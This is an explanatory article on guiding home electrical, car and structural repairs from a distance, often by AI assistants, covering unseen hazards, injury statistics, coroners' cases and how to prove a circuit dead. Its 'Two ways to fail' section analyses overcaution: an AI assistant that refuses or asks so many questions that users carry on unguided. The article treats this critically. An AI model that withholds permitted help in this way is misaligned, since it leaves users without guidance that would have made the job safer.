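# Guiding electrical, car and structural repairs from a distance when the hazards are out of sight

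## What is different about guiding a repair from a distance?

Remote repair guidance means talking a person through a repair from a distance. Tradespeople have long done this by telephone for friends and customers, and many householders now ask a chatbot or voice assistant instead. The assistant is the remote adviser, today often an AI system; a human in that role is called a remote expert. The user is the person doing the repair. Bad advice about a dripping tap usually leads to a wet floor, but electrical, car and structural repairs can electrocute, burn or crush the user. The hazard is often above a ceiling, under a car or inside a wall, so the assistant learns of it only if the user finds it and mentions it.

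### One ceiling light

Suppose a user writes that the hall light has died and asks how to replace it with a new one, which is already out of its box. The assistant gives a sensible list of steps: switch off the circuit at the breaker, take down the old fitting, note which wire goes where, connect the new one the same way, and screw it into place. A minute later the user writes, "ok it's off, next".

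The assistant now knows only that a light has failed, the user has a replacement, and something is switched off. That may be the breaker, or it may be the wall switch, which the user flicked before starting and thinks does the same thing. To move on to the wiring, the assistant has to assume that the user means the breaker, that its label is correct, and that no other circuit runs through the same ceiling box. It also cannot tell from the user's words what the old light hangs from or what the user is standing on.

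A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a live wire or an unsteady stepladder. Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how bad that harm would be. The same wire can pose different risks, because a brief shock that only startles someone standing on the floor can throw someone off a ladder. In many houses the supply cable runs to the ceiling first and then down to the switch, so one wire above the light stays live when the switch is off. If the hall is wired this way and only the switch is off, the user is about to touch an unseen hazard, which is a hazard present at the job that the user hasn't mentioned or shown.

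An assistant cannot list the unseen hazards in a particular hall, but it can list what it has not yet established. An unresolved state is a fact about the job that the next step depends on and that the conversation has not settled. A check is a question, look or measurement that settles it. Many unresolved states turn out to be harmless, and the breaker probably does feed the light named on its label, but the user sends the same message in the harmless case as in the lethal one.

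| Unresolved state | Why the next step depends on it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| What "off" refers to | The wall switch can leave a wire live in the ceiling | Ask which switch or breaker the user moved |
| Whether the wires are dead | Labels can be wrong, and a second circuit may share the box | Test the wires with a voltage tester, and try the tester on a known live source before and after |
| Who else is at home | Someone may switch the circuit back on | Ask, and have the user warn them |
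| What the user is standing on | A small shock or a slip can become a fall | Ask, or request a photograph |
| What holds the old fitting up | The new light may be heavier | Compare the weights and look at the support |
| Whether the cable has an earth wire | A metal fitting generally needs one | Look, once the wires are dead and the fitting is down |

Some of these checks are more reliable than others. Asking whether the power is off takes seconds, but the user can only say what they believe, and someone who has misread a breaker label will say in good faith that it is off. A voltage test gives evidence about the wire itself, provided that the user has a tester and uses it properly. The test has to come before the user looks for an earth wire, because they must take the fitting down to see whether there is one.

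### What a manual, an electrician and an assistant can notice

The writer of a printed manual can't see any reader's home and has to anticipate every reader at once, so a reader whose ceiling differs from the drawing gets no further help. The manual's advantage is that the reader knows the drawing shows some other ceiling, whereas a chatbot that replies about "your hall light" can give the impression that it has seen the fixture.

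An electrician in the hall notices the ladder, the scorch mark on the old fitting and the smell of burnt insulation without having to ask. She can go to the breaker herself. If the user reaches for the wrong wire, she can shout or take the screwdriver away before the user touches the wire.

The remote assistant has part of each position. Unlike a manual, it can ask questions and change its advice when an answer is unexpected. iFixit, which publishes repair guides and sells parts and tools, makes this the main argument for FixBot, its AI repair helper. It describes a person who is halfway through a job, sees something that doesn't match the picture in the guide, and wants to know whether that is normal. But the assistant relies on the user to notice the mismatch and report it, and its correction comes in words, sometimes after the user has already acted.

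iFixit also argues that a general chatbot does not know what is inside a device, whereas FixBot searches 125,000 repair guides and a large store of manuals. For a tablet computer that is a good answer, since units of the same model come with much the same parts inside. It is a weaker answer for a car, where the manual describes the jacking points but not the rust on them. A hall ceiling has no model number, and its wiring may be the work of several previous owners.

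So the user has to supply the missing facts, and users do not volunteer much. The largest record of this is *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 30,000 conversations with TWIZ-v2, a cooking and DIY assistant available to anyone in the United States on Amazon's Alexa devices. Users' utterances averaged about three words, against nearly 13 in a comparison set of dialogues by crowdworkers. The most frequent spoken request was for the next step. Questions and other in-depth requests made up 8.8% of real interactions, against 47.5% in the crowdworkers' dialogues.

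People may well tell a newer assistant more than they told TWIZ-v2. It was more rigid than current chatbots and read out ready-made instructions, and many of its users were only browsing. Even so, its real users said less than crowdworkers did, with replies close to "Ok it's off, next", so a developer who tests an assistant on dialogues from talkative volunteers will overestimate how much users will tell it about the job.

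### What each channel carries

When users describe a job in typed text, they decide what to mention, and that decision requires some of the knowledge they came for.

A photograph shows things the user did not think to describe, but only from the angle and at the moment the user chose. In iFixit's launch text, the writer describes trying FixBot on his own gas furnace, which he had never touched. FixBot identified the inlet temperature sensor and then looked up the error code in the manual. That is useful for diagnosis, but a picture of a sensor doesn't show whether gas is escaping or whether the user has shut off the supply.

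The big American home-improvement chains have built their assistants mainly on these two channels. The Home Depot (2026) reports that its assistant, Magic Apron, takes typed questions, dictated questions and pictures, gives project guidance, and handles millions of questions a month. Lowe's presents its assistant, Mylow, as a source of clear steps for projects of varying complexity (*Meet Mylow*, 2025). OpenAI (2026), whose models run Mylow, says it gives step-by-step guidance and product recommendations, and that shoppers who use it buy at three times the rate of online shoppers who do not. This figure is poor evidence that the assistant causes sales, because people who ask about a project may already intend to buy. It does show that a retailer counts purchases as success, and an assistant that told more people to call an electrician would not obviously do better on that measure.

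Speaking frees the user's hands, which matters on a ladder, but it gives the assistant little more information about the ceiling than typing does. According to iFixit's *FixBot Pro*, voice mode requires a paid plan, while free accounts get chat and up to ten photographs a day. Free accounts are also limited to seven messages in any half hour. A user who answered the six checks in the table one at a time would nearly reach that limit before connecting a wire.

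Noise and other people talking are also a problem. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* warns that its current voice mode, Live, works best with one speaker and may respond when people are talking to each other. Two people often do this job together, with one at the light and the other calling out from the breaker panel.

Live video lets the assistant see things the user hasn't reported, though it may not notice everything in the frame. Google offers this in Gemini Live and Search Live. Lanquist (2026), in *Here's how to ask Gemini Live for help with anything you see*, invites people to point a phone at an object and ask for repair instructions. Google's *Search Live is expanding globally* gives the example of installing a shelving unit and lists the service as available in more than 200 countries and territories. Google's *Gemini Live* describes an assistant that can also highlight objects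 on the user's screen. Highlighting a wire shows which one the assistant means more clearly than calling it "the brown one."

ChatGPT's newer mode, Live, accepts images but not live video, so subscribers who want video must currently switch to an older mode called Advanced. OpenAI is due to retire Advanced on December 11, 2026, but McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that video will keep running on it until Live can take over.

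Smart glasses put the camera on the user's face, so both hands stay free and the picture follows the head. Meta sells glasses with a feature called Live AI, which lets the wearer hold a continuous spoken conversation with an AI that uses the camera view. The same glasses can connect a blind or partially sighted wearer to a sighted volunteer through an app called Be My Eyes. According to Meta, the volunteer sees what the camera captures and talks the wearer through a task. The volunteer is not necessarily an expert, and may know nothing about wiring.

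### How many people ask, and about what

Companies with a stake in the results paid for the available surveys. Guardian Service, an insurer, found that more than two in five US homeowners had turned to AI for repairs or maintenance. The Pennsylvania Association of Realtors' *2 in 5 Homeowners Turn to AI for Home Repair Advice* lists the most common subjects as general handyman tasks (34%), appliance repair (33%), pest control (26%) and plumbing (25%). Electrical work was the subject on which the most people did not trust AI (42%), and 38% did not trust it on foundations.

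Some people still ask about wiring. Woo reports in *Home Repair Advice from AI Cuts Costs 47%, Experts Warn of Risks* that, in the same survey, 13% had used AI to guide electrical work and about 22% had carried out its repair suggestions without consulting a professional, though they may have asked a friend. Neither account gives the sample size, and Woo does not specify whether the percentages count everyone surveyed or only people who had used AI. If they count only people who had used AI, then roughly one homeowner in eleven acted on its suggestions without consulting a professional, and one in twenty used it to guide electrical work.

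Of those who asked AI for advice, 17% followed it fully and 74% followed it in part. Following only part of the advice is sometimes cautious, but it can also mean doing the wiring steps and skipping the voltage test.

The British figures are lower. HomeServe, which sells home repair services, commissioned Opinium to poll 2,000 UK adults in February 2025. HomeServe's *Over 12 million UK adults rely on AI to help them* reports that 23% had used AI to look up repair or maintenance instructions. The most common jobs were minor ones: leaking taps, blocked drains and bleeding radiators. Only 16% would consider using AI for trickier work such as new lighting, a thermostat or a socket. The poll is nearly two years old, and use has probably grown since. Younger people were more likely to ask AI in both countries, with 50% of Generation Z doing so in the American survey and 36% in the British one.

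A third survey, by the insurer Allianz UK, seems to contradict both, largely because it asked a different question. *No room for AI when it comes to DIY* (Claims Magazine, 2025) reports that just 1% of people would turn to AI first for advice on jobs around the home. For traditional jobs such as painting or assembling furniture, 38% would ask their partner, according to *DIY disasters cost UK homeowners, but AI not the preferred solution* (Araullo, 2025). Someone who asks a partner first and a chatbot second would count as a user in the Guardian Service survey but not in Allianz's 1%.

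Insurers pay for some botched repairs and HomeServe earns money when people call for help, so all three sponsors gain if the public is wary of AI advice. There is more reason to doubt their figures for distrust than their figures for use, which go against that interest. None of these figures measures how often the advice led to an injury.

### Two ways to fail

The assistant in the hall can guide the user into harm without saying anything false, just by answering "next" with the step about the wires before it is clear what "off" means.

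It can also withhold help that would have made the user safer. If it replies that electrical work is dangerous and that the user should hire an electrician, some users will, but others already have the new light and will carry on, partly to save money. By Woo's account, homeowners who followed AI advice reported saving 47% on average. The users who carry on do the work with the wall switch off and nobody to ask about the breaker. Sometimes no professional is available, either. The iFixit launch text opens with a seller's anecdote about a fairly ordinary situation, in which a trailer lost a wheel in freezing weather, a garage was closed for lack of staff, and a roadside helper could only change tyres.

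An assistant can fail in this second way without refusing, by asking so many questions that the user gives up on it. Ferreira and colleagues found that people generally ended a session after only one or two replies in which the system had failed to understand them. A user in a hurry may see little difference between such a reply and a safety question, even though a safety question doesn't mean the system has failed to understand.

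If the assistant gives a step that leads to a shock, an investigator or a court can read that step in the transcript. If it declines and the user gets the same shock ten minutes later, the transcript ends with a recommendation to call an electrician, and a company that judged its assistant by transcripts alone would count the failure as a success.

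## Who is hurt doing their own repairs, and how?

Injury figures can't show how often an assistant's instructions hurt people. If a user following those instructions gets a shock and falls off a stepladder, a company has the transcript of the advice and a hospital has a record of the injury, but the coders who turn hospital records into statistics have no field for the advice. The figures do give a fair idea of which repairs people die doing, and how, if the reader knows what each figure counts.

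### How an injury becomes a number

The main American source on non-fatal injuries is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator of household goods, runs it in about 100 hospitals. Coders read emergency department records and enter each patient's age, diagnosis, injured body part and any product mentioned. The hospitals are a sample, so statisticians weight each case to represent many others across the country. About two-thirds of the hospitals also report injuries that involve no consumer product. *2020-2021 Non-Traffic Surveillance System Non-Crash Injuries Database User’s Manual* (Anderson and Glaser, 2024) explains how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, uses this broader collection to count vehicle injuries that happen outside crashes.

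The user who fell off the stepladder would be hard to find there. Coders choose only the most severe diagnosis, so they would record a broken hip rather than the electric shock. The product code might be for a ladder, and Anderson and Glaser warn that a code shows only that the record mentions a product, not that the product played a direct role. The repair might then appear only in the narrative, which is limited to 400 characters. If the emergency staff wrote only that the patient had fallen off a ladder at home, a researcher looking for electrical repairs would miss the case.

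Many injured people never go to an emergency department. In *A web-based prospective cohort study of home, leisure, school and sports injuries*, Rojas Castro, Orriols and colleagues (2021) asked French volunteers to report every injury of these types between 2014 and 2019, however slight. Of the 2,483 injuries reported, 64% needed neither an emergency department visit nor a hospital stay, yet these caused 38% of the lost days of work and study. Do-it-yourself (DIY) work accounted for 9% of the reported injuries. These percentages are rough, because the volunteers were older and better off than the French population, and only 8,640 people took part after nearly four million email invitations.

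Researchers study deaths using death certificates and coroners' files. A certificate gives the medical cause and a line or two on what happened, which may mention a ladder but not why the person was on it. A coroner, the official who investigates unexpected deaths, collects police statements, medical findings and relatives' accounts. These files are the fullest source, and in Australia they are nearly complete. In *The Epidemiology of Work-Related Fatalities in Australia*, Driscoll (2002) found files for 99.7% of the deaths he was looking for.

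Even a full case file may not show whether someone was working when they died. *Societal burden of work on injury deaths in New Zealand, 2005–14* reviewed 7,707 deaths and could not establish this in 15% of them. Nine in ten of those cases were road crashes in which the purpose of the trip was unknown, so the problem is probably smaller for a man who dies under a car in his own driveway.

### Electric shock

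*Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) estimates that 110 Americans died in 2018, 100 in 2019 and 90 in 2020 in accidental, non-work electrocutions that involved a consumer product. Its estimate for each year from 2011 to 2017 was between 50 and 70. CPSC's *Electrocutions* page lists no later edition.

A large part of these totals is estimated. CPSC staff read 2,461 death certificates for the decade and identified 410 deaths that clearly belonged in the count. Another 642 were too vague to classify, for instance because the certificate recorded a fatal shock at home but mentioned no product. The staff assumed that the vague cases divided in the same proportions as the clear ones from the same kind of place. Of the 122 certificates for deaths at homes in 2020, for example, 46 belonged in the count, 29 did not, and 47 were unclear. The staff therefore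 added about 29 of the unclear deaths to the 46, before some smaller adjustments. Their estimate for the decade is 716 deaths, more than two in five of which are an allowance for vague or missing certificates.

The product categories cover only the 410 identified deaths. The table combines some of the smaller ones.

| Product involved | Deaths identified, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|
| Appliances | 66 |
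| Fractal wood burning | 65 |
| Ladders, poles and antennas | 61 |
| Wiring, electrical boxes and outlets, lighting | 54 |
| Power tools and welding equipment | 25 |
| Electric cords and extension cords | 20 |
| Pools, whirlpools and hot tubs | 19 |
| Everything else | 100 |

Fractal wood burning is a craft in which people use high voltage to burn branching patterns into wood, often with parts taken from a microwave oven. It first appears in the figures in 2016, and by 2018–2020 it accounted for a third of the identified deaths. It also explains most of the recent rise in identified deaths, from about 35 a year in 2011–2017 to 55 a year in 2018–2020. Without wood burning, they rose only from 33 to 37. The true effect may be larger, since Hanway and colleagues think some deaths listed under appliances, jumper cables and homemade devices were also caused by wood burning. An assistant could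 see this hazard as an ordinary repair question, because a user asking how to remove a microwave's transformer might not mention wood.

The count includes deaths in which a household product, such as a ladder, pole or antenna, touched a power line. Many of these deaths most likely happened when someone raised a long metal object into an overhead cable. A person can die this way while clearing a gutter, without opening any electrical fitting.

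These figures don't separate electrocutions during repairs from other electrocutions. An appliance death might be someone repairing a clothes dryer or someone who touched a faulty one with wet hands. CPSC also excludes some of the most relevant deaths, those from direct contact with installed wiring when no other consumer product was involved, although it does count outlets, switches and electrical boxes. If someone opens a wall and touches a live cable, CPSC may not count the death, but it would if he hit the same cable with a drill. The 54 deaths in the wiring row are therefore probably an undercount.

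Men died nearly nine times as often as women over the decade. People aged 45 to 64 had the highest death rate in 2018–2020, at 0.45 deaths per million people a year, compared with 0.31 for the whole population. Part of that gap may come from who does the jobs, but CPSC has no figures on this.

### Cars that come down

More Americans die under falling cars than from electrocution by household products. NHTSA's *Non-Traffic Surveillance* (2020) reports that vehicles crushed 143 people a year to death in non-crash incidents from 2008 to 2011, and describes the usual case as someone working under a vehicle when it falls from its supports. An earlier count, NHTSA's *Not-in-Traffic Surveillance* (2015), gives 125 a year for 2005 to 2007. Both counts come from death certificates and don't separate people working at home from paid mechanics.

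Accidental carbon monoxide poisoning from vehicle exhaust killed almost as many, another 114 people a year in 2008–2011, typically in an enclosed space such as a garage. NHTSA does not give the share who were repairing the vehicle. The same data show two deaths a year from electrocution.

Product Safety Australia, the national regulator's consumer site, reports around 120 deaths from DIY car maintenance in Australia since 2000, with an average of five deaths and 160 injuries a year. Most of the victims were men, and most were aged 40 to 49. The typical victim was under the vehicle and had lifted or supported it wrongly, and many of the deaths involved a jack. In an interview on the site, a woman whose husband died when his car rolled off its ramps describes him as very knowledgeable about working under cars.

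In March 2024 the Victorian coroner Audrey Jamieson reported, in *Finding into Death without Inquest*, on the death of a retired diesel mechanic of 70 who had been repairing his stepson's vehicle at the stepson's house. People who knew him described him as extremely cautious and not someone who took short cuts. His stepson's wife spoke to him at about 11 am, went shopping, and found him unresponsive under the vehicle at about 3 pm. The carport stood on rocky, sloping ground. Police found the jack leaning on uneven gravel and a rope running from the front of the vehicle to a carport post.

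The rope suggests that he had noticed the slope and tried to deal with it. Jamieson mentions no manual, video or other instructions, and does not explain why he trusted the jack. Her researchers found 25 deaths in Victoria between January 2010 and October 2021 in which the vehicle's support failed. All the victims were men, aged 18 to 75. She recommended a new safety campaign, as another coroner had done after an earlier death on unsuitable ground. A leaflet would probably have taught this man little, but somebody asking him what the jack was standing on might have made him look again.

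### Where the 4,800 jack injuries come from

NHTSA's *Injuries Associated With Hazards Involving Motor Vehicle “Jack Failures”* (1998) is the source of the often repeated figure of about 4,800 American jack injuries a year. This short research note covers November 1994 to October 1995, when the 79 hospitals then in NEISS treated 102 such cases. Weighting these cases gave a national estimate of 4,822, so each patient represents about 47 people. NHTSA had no money for follow-up interviews and called the work a preliminary look.

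The name "jack failure" is also misleading. NHTSA used it for any case in which the vehicle was thought to have moved because the jack or the car shifted, or the jack collapsed or lost pressure. The jack failed in 18% of the estimated injuries. In 74%, the jack or the vehicle slipped or fell, which can happen even when a working jack is put in the wrong place. About 40% of the injured were repairing the vehicle and 19% were changing a tyre, but for 36% the records gave no specific activity.

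Hospitals sent 96% of these patients home after treatment. Bruises were the most common injury, and the hand, wrist or finger was the part most often hurt. About one in twenty patients had an amputation. All 102 patients were male. NHTSA concluded only that such injuries to women are too rare to estimate from a sample of this size.

Newer estimates are more than twice as high. For 2011 and 2012, NHTSA estimated 13,000 jack and hoist injuries a year. *2016-2017 Non-Traffic Surveillance (NTS) System Noncrash Injuries Database User’s Manual* (Stern, 2019) gives 9,000 a year, usually involving someone working on or repairing a vehicle, plus 3,000 during tyre changes. For 2020 and 2021, Anderson and Glaser give 9,000 and 2,000 respectively. The recent categories include any injury that happened while someone was using a jack or hoist, whether or not the vehicle moved, so the increase since the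 1990s does not mean that jacks have become more dangerous. A reasonable current American figure is about 11,000 injuries a year, which leaves out deaths.

### Falls, cuts and strained backs

Most DIY injuries are much less dramatic. ACC, New Zealand's public accident insurer, accepted about 19,500 DIY claims in 2024 (*Take time with your DIY*, 2025). Of these, 11,567 were for soft-tissue injuries such as strains, 4,447 were for cuts, punctures and stings, and 1,281 were for something in the eye or another opening of the body. Fractures and dislocations made up 677 claims, or about 3.5%. Lifting, lowering, loading or unloading came before 3,921 of the injuries.

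*DIY injuries* (2017), from Australia's national health statistics agency, AIHW, covers people admitted to hospital in 2013–14. Falling from a ladder was the most common cause, and 63% of the injuries from falls included a fracture. The rate was 22 per 100,000 for males over 15 and 5 per 100,000 for females, and men of 65 and over were the largest group. Fractures are common in these figures but rare in the insurance figures, mainly because people with strained backs may claim insurance but are seldom admitted to hospital.

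AIHW counted only falls and injuries from tools and machinery, so electric shocks and falling cars could not have ranked first. An older Australian study, *Prevention of injuries associated with Do-It-Yourself activities* (Routley and Ozanne-Smith, 1995), used emergency, admission and coroners' data and found that grinders, lawnmowers and ladders were among the leading causes of injury.

Collapses during home alterations are harder to trace. ACC gives no separate number for them and would count a person hurt by a falling ceiling under fractures or soft-tissue injuries. AIHW's definition would exclude that person unless a fall or a tool was also involved. The lack of a collapse figure in these two sources therefore doesn't show that removing a wall is safe.

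A small mistake can be fatal. In September 2020, a 79-year-old Tasmanian man fell from a ladder and came indoors with a head wound. He told his wife, "I didn't bother to put the chock under the ladder", and died two days later, The Area News reports in *Ladder deaths among home DIY dangers*. He evidently knew the precaution, so telling him about it again might have changed nothing, but asking him whether the chock was in place might have made a difference.

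The other man died after stepping on an overhang while doing maintenance around a home. In a finding published by the Magistrates Court of Tasmania, the coroner thought that fatigue, or the distraction of talking to others, had perhaps contributed. A voice assistant could distract a person on a roof in the same way.

### Why the counts cannot rank jobs by danger

These injury counts can't show whether one job is more dangerous than another, because they don't account for how often people do each job. In the 2024 ACC figures, 4,221 injuries followed the use of something that was not a machine, presumably mostly hand tools, and 1,266 followed the use of a machine. The first count is more than three times the second, but that doesn't mean hand tools are more than three times as dangerous.

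ACC's announcement doesn't include hours of use, so its claim counts can't show whether hand tools or machines are more dangerous per hour. Suppose, for illustration, that New Zealanders spent a million hours that year using machines on DIY jobs, which gives 1,266 claims per million hours. If they also spent a million hours using hand tools, the hand tools were more dangerous, at 4,221 claims per million hours. But if they spent ten million hours using hand tools, which is equally plausible, the rate for hand tools falls to 422 and the machines were three times as dangerous.

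We cannot calculate injury rates without knowing how much of each activity people do, and that figure is missing. Rojas Castro and colleagues make the same point about their French volunteers, whose pattern of injuries reflects a combination of the risk of each activity, the time people spend on it and their own vulnerability. This limits comparisons between groups of people as well as between jobs. The injured are mostly men in middle age or older, but without knowing how many hours each group spends on ladders and under cars, we cannot conclude that a woman of 30 is safer doing the same work.

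Comparisons between amateurs and tradespeople have the same problem. In *Work-related fatalities involving construction activities in Australia*, Mitchell, Driscoll and colleagues found 10.4 deaths per 100,000 construction workers a year in 1989–1992, down from 15.3 in 1982–1984. For 1989–1992, Driscoll put the rate for all workers at 5.5 and counted 296 people aged 15 and over who died doing unpaid tasks around a home, or 74 a year.

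Australia then had roughly 13 million people of that age, so the home rate comes to about 0.6 per 100,000. This can't be compared directly with the far higher rate for building work, because construction workers spend much of the year on site, while the 13 million include everyone who never picked up a tool. The 296 deaths also include those from housework and gardening, as well as repairs. Per hour spent, home repairs were deadlier in those years than car care, home improvements or gardening. These figures don't show whether an electrician is safer than a householder working at the same ceiling, though it would be surprising if training and a voltage tester made no difference.

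Professionals die in the same ways. New York FACE's *Vehicle Repair Fatal Injury Facts*, from a state programme that investigates deaths at work, records 12 workers who died while repairing vehicles in upstate New York between 1992 and 2006. One was a mechanic whose hydraulic jack failed, and another was repairing the brakes of a truck on a slope when it rolled back over him. The programme gives employers much the same advice that Product Safety Australia gives amateurs, which is to chock the wheels, use stands, and work on ground that will bear the load.

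### What an assistant should attend to first

An assistant should first find out whether the job will put the user under a vehicle, on a ladder or roof, within reach of a live conductor, or in a closed garage with an engine running. The death records are good enough to support asking about these four hazards first, but not to rank them by risk per hour. Lifting technique and eye protection would come first by claim counts, but they need only a brief mention, since a strained back usually heals.

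The user's description may not reveal these hazards. Someone who asks "How do I replace this exhaust bracket?" may already be lying under the car, and someone who asks "How do I get this aerial down?" may not mention the power line beside the chimney. In such cases the assistant has to work out from the job where the user's body will be, then ask what is holding up the car or what the aerial's pole could touch.

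Even when a person says confidently that they are experienced, the assistant should still ask about the ground. The retired mechanic who died in Victoria had worked with vehicles all his life, but gravel is unstable however skilled the mechanic is. His death does not prove that experience gives no protection, since nobody knows how many careful mechanics work under cars without harm.

It also helps to ask whether anyone else is nearby. Up to four hours passed between the mechanic's last conversation and when someone found him, and an assistant that stops getting replies cannot tell a trapped user from one who has put the phone down. The coroner's finding does not suggest that a companion would have saved him, but a second person can notice the silence and, unlike most assistants, can call for help.

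## Which hazards do a description and a photograph leave out?

A photograph of the hall ceiling would show the old fitting, but it would look the same whether the wires behind the fitting were live or dead. A sharper photograph or a longer message from the user would not help, because voltage is invisible.

### Why hazards stay unseen

No camera can show voltage, the force in a compressed spring, or petrol vapour lying on a garage floor. Other hazards are hidden beneath a surface, such as a cable under plaster or rot inside a joist. Earlier owners leave undocumented work, so a house or car may not match its labels, its drawings or what its age suggests. Some hazards are in plain view, but the user doesn't know they matter and leaves them out of the message and the picture. Some faults cause harm only after the lamp has lit or the car has started and the user has put the tools away.

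Several of these reasons can apply to one hazard, and all of them apply to asbestos board behind a tiled wall. Tiles cover the board, an earlier builder left no record of it, few householders would recognise it, its fibres are too small to photograph, and the disease they cause takes decades to appear.

The reason a hazard is missing from a description or photograph determines which check can help. Another photograph is useful when the user has left something out of the frame. Checking for voltage requires a meter, and finding out what a wall supports usually requires someone to look from the loft or lift a floorboard.

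Even experienced construction workers overlook many of the hazards in a photograph. Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020), in *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, showed 287 American construction workers two site photographs each and asked them to report every hazard. Safety professionals had already listed the hazards in each photograph. The workers, who had been in the industry for 13 years on average, reported about 60% of the hazards involving gravity, 44% of the electrical ones, 15% of those involving pressure and 8% of the chemical ones.

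The figure for pressure is based on only five hazards. Some workers may also have noticed a hazard but not thought it worth reporting. A remote assistant doesn't learn about a hazard if the worker either misses it or doesn't mention it. Householders would probably report less than these workers did.

### A dark lamp and a live wire

The hall light has failed, so it is dark whether its circuit is on or off. If it worked, the user could leave it on and switch off breakers until it went out, which is the simplest way to check that the circuit is off. A new bulb may make this check possible again, but the light going out would show only that current has stopped flowing through the lamp.

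B&Q's *How to understand lighting circuits* describes loop-in wiring, which leaves a wire live above a light even when the light is switched off. The circuit cable runs in and out of the ceiling rose, the cover that hides the connections, and a separate cable runs from the rose to the wall switch. One core of the switch cable may be live despite having the neutral's colour, and should carry a brown sleeve as a warning. If an earlier owner left the sleeve off, the live core will look like a neutral even in a sharp photograph.

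Turning off the breaker is safer if the user finds the right one. Gul, Kanwal and Meier collected photographs of American home panels in 2025 for *Understanding real-world practices of circuit breaker labeling in residential electrical panels*. Only 66 of the 394 usable sets, about one in six, showed a list on the door that covered all or most of the breakers in mostly specific terms. Many lists repeated an entry such as "lights" for several breakers. Some of the other panels had labels beside the breakers instead. The sample does not represent the whole country.

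Those photographs could not show whether a label was correct. In an earlier round of the survey, many people also left the inside of the panel door out of their pictures. Gul and colleagues then asked for it explicitly, but 58 of the 452 submissions still didn't show enough to judge the list.

One box can also hold wires from two circuits. In *Breaker off but outlet still hot!?*, mickman (2006) told a building forum that he had turned off a breaker to replace a wall outlet and found one side of the outlet still live. The first reply suggested two circuits with a shared neutral, a reasonable guess based only on a three-line message.

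### A wire that becomes live when someone disconnects it

In June 2011 a 26-year-old apprentice electrician in Anchorage was fatally shocked on her first day on the job while removing ceiling lights from an office. According to the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Fatalgram 11-07*, she turned off the wall switch, but the breaker was still on. She climbed back up a stepladder and held a non-contact voltage tester near the wires, and a co-worker said that the tester indicated no voltage. She then started to take the connections apart. The contractor concluded that she received the shock while separating the neutral wire.

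The neutral wire carries current from a lamp back to the supply. While it is intact, it stays within a few volts of earth, so a voltage tester does not detect it. If a second circuit shares the neutral and has a lamp switched on, separating the neutral wires cuts off the return path for that lamp's current, and the loose end on the lamp's side rises to the full supply voltage. A person who touches both that end and an earthed metal box completes the circuit. At 120 volts, with a lamp of 240 ohms and a body of about 1,000 ohms, the current is 120 ÷ 1,240, or roughly a tenth of an ampere, which is enough to stop a heart.

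The apprentice may have used her tester properly, even though a laboratory found it in working order and the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development took this to mean that she had not. Jefferson Lab's *Implement a Conservative Approach when Working with Multi-wire Branch Circuits* (2016) passes on a lesson from Hanford, another US government site, where an electrician saw a spark as he separated two neutral wires behind an old outlet. Neither the panel's list of circuits nor the wiring in the box had suggested a shared neutral, and there was no voltage to detect until he pulled the wires apart. If the Anchorage neutral behaved in the same way, the apprentice's tester would have stayed dark even when used properly.

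EFCOG's *Managing Hazards of Multiwire Branch Circuits Installed Before the 2008 NEC* (2018), written by contractors at US Energy Department sites, lists some signs of a multiwire branch circuit, such as a box with more live wires than neutrals or with several neutrals under one connector. Since 2008, American wiring rules have required a way to disconnect all the live wires of such a circuit together, often a tie between the breaker handles, but older installations may not have one.

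An electrician can also put a clamp meter, which measures current without breaking the circuit, around the neutral. If it detects current, another circuit is using that neutral. A zero reading may only mean that everything on the other circuit was off then, and an appliance such as a fridge can start a minute later. EFCOG therefore advises electricians to wear insulating protection while separating neutrals, and to test each loose wire against earth immediately afterwards.

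The person who caused the fault may not know about it either. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, investigated the death of a worker who handled the neutral wire of a switched-off circuit. Someone had joined it to the neutral of a live circuit, and company officials believed the worker had done this himself earlier in the same job.

British electricians call one version of this a borrowed neutral, and hall and landing lights are a common place to find it. A householder's simplest protection is to turn off the main switch instead of one breaker, since that disconnects every circuit on the panel. This does not help in the rare case where the neutral comes from a different panel.

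### Proving dead, step by step

Electricians use a fixed routine to establish that a circuit is dead. The best instrument for it is a two-pole tester, which has two probes on a lead and lights up when there is a voltage between them. HSE's *Electrical test equipment for use on low voltage electrical systems* (2015), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends one of these or a proper test lamp. The order of the steps matters:

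1. Turn off the circuit, then lock the breaker or tape it over, so that nobody turns it back on.
2. Try the tester on a proving unit, a small device that produces a test voltage, or on a source known to be live.
3. Expose the connections without touching any metal, and test between live and neutral, live and earth, and neutral and earth. If there is more than one cable in the box, test every conductor.
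4. Try the tester on the proving unit or live source again.

The last step, trying the tester a second time, catches one that failed during the job. Without it, the user can't tell a flat battery or a broken lead from a dead wire. SELECT's *Safe Isolation* (2022), from the Scottish electrical trade association, treats a known live source as a last resort for these trials, because it exposes the person testing to a live conductor. Few householders own a proving unit, so they usually use a live source.

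Step 3 tests several pairs of wires because testing only one pair can give a misleading result. If the neutral is broken, a test between live and neutral may show no voltage even though the live wire is at full voltage. A test between live and earth would detect that voltage, but some old lighting circuits have no earth wire, so a reading of no voltage is much weaker evidence that the circuit is dead. The routine also doesn't reveal a shared neutral that is still intact, so the user has to leave joined neutrals together or test again after separating them.

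The probes themselves can cause an accident. HSE says the tip should have no more than 4 millimetres of bare metal, because a longer tip can touch a live terminal and the earthed box at once and start an arc.

### How testers mislead

Many householders who own a tester have the non-contact kind, a plastic pen that glows or beeps near a live wire. HSE accepts these pens for finding live wires but not for proving that a wire is dead. The pen's tip and the wire act as the plates of a tiny capacitor, and alternating voltage drives a very small current through it, the pen and the user's body to earth. EC&M's *What Do You Know About Capacitive Voltage Sensors?* explains that without a good enough path through the user, the signal is too weak to set off the pen. Earthed metal around the wire blocks the signal altogether.

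Manufacturers give much the same warnings. Bosch tells users whose tester detects nothing to take off their gloves and hold it firmly. Testboy adds that thick insulation, distance, weak batteries or a user who is fully isolated from earth can stop a tester from detecting voltage. Someone in rubber-soled shoes on a dry fibreglass stepladder may be almost that isolated. An ordinary tester pen also can't detect the direct current that solar panels and electric car batteries produce.

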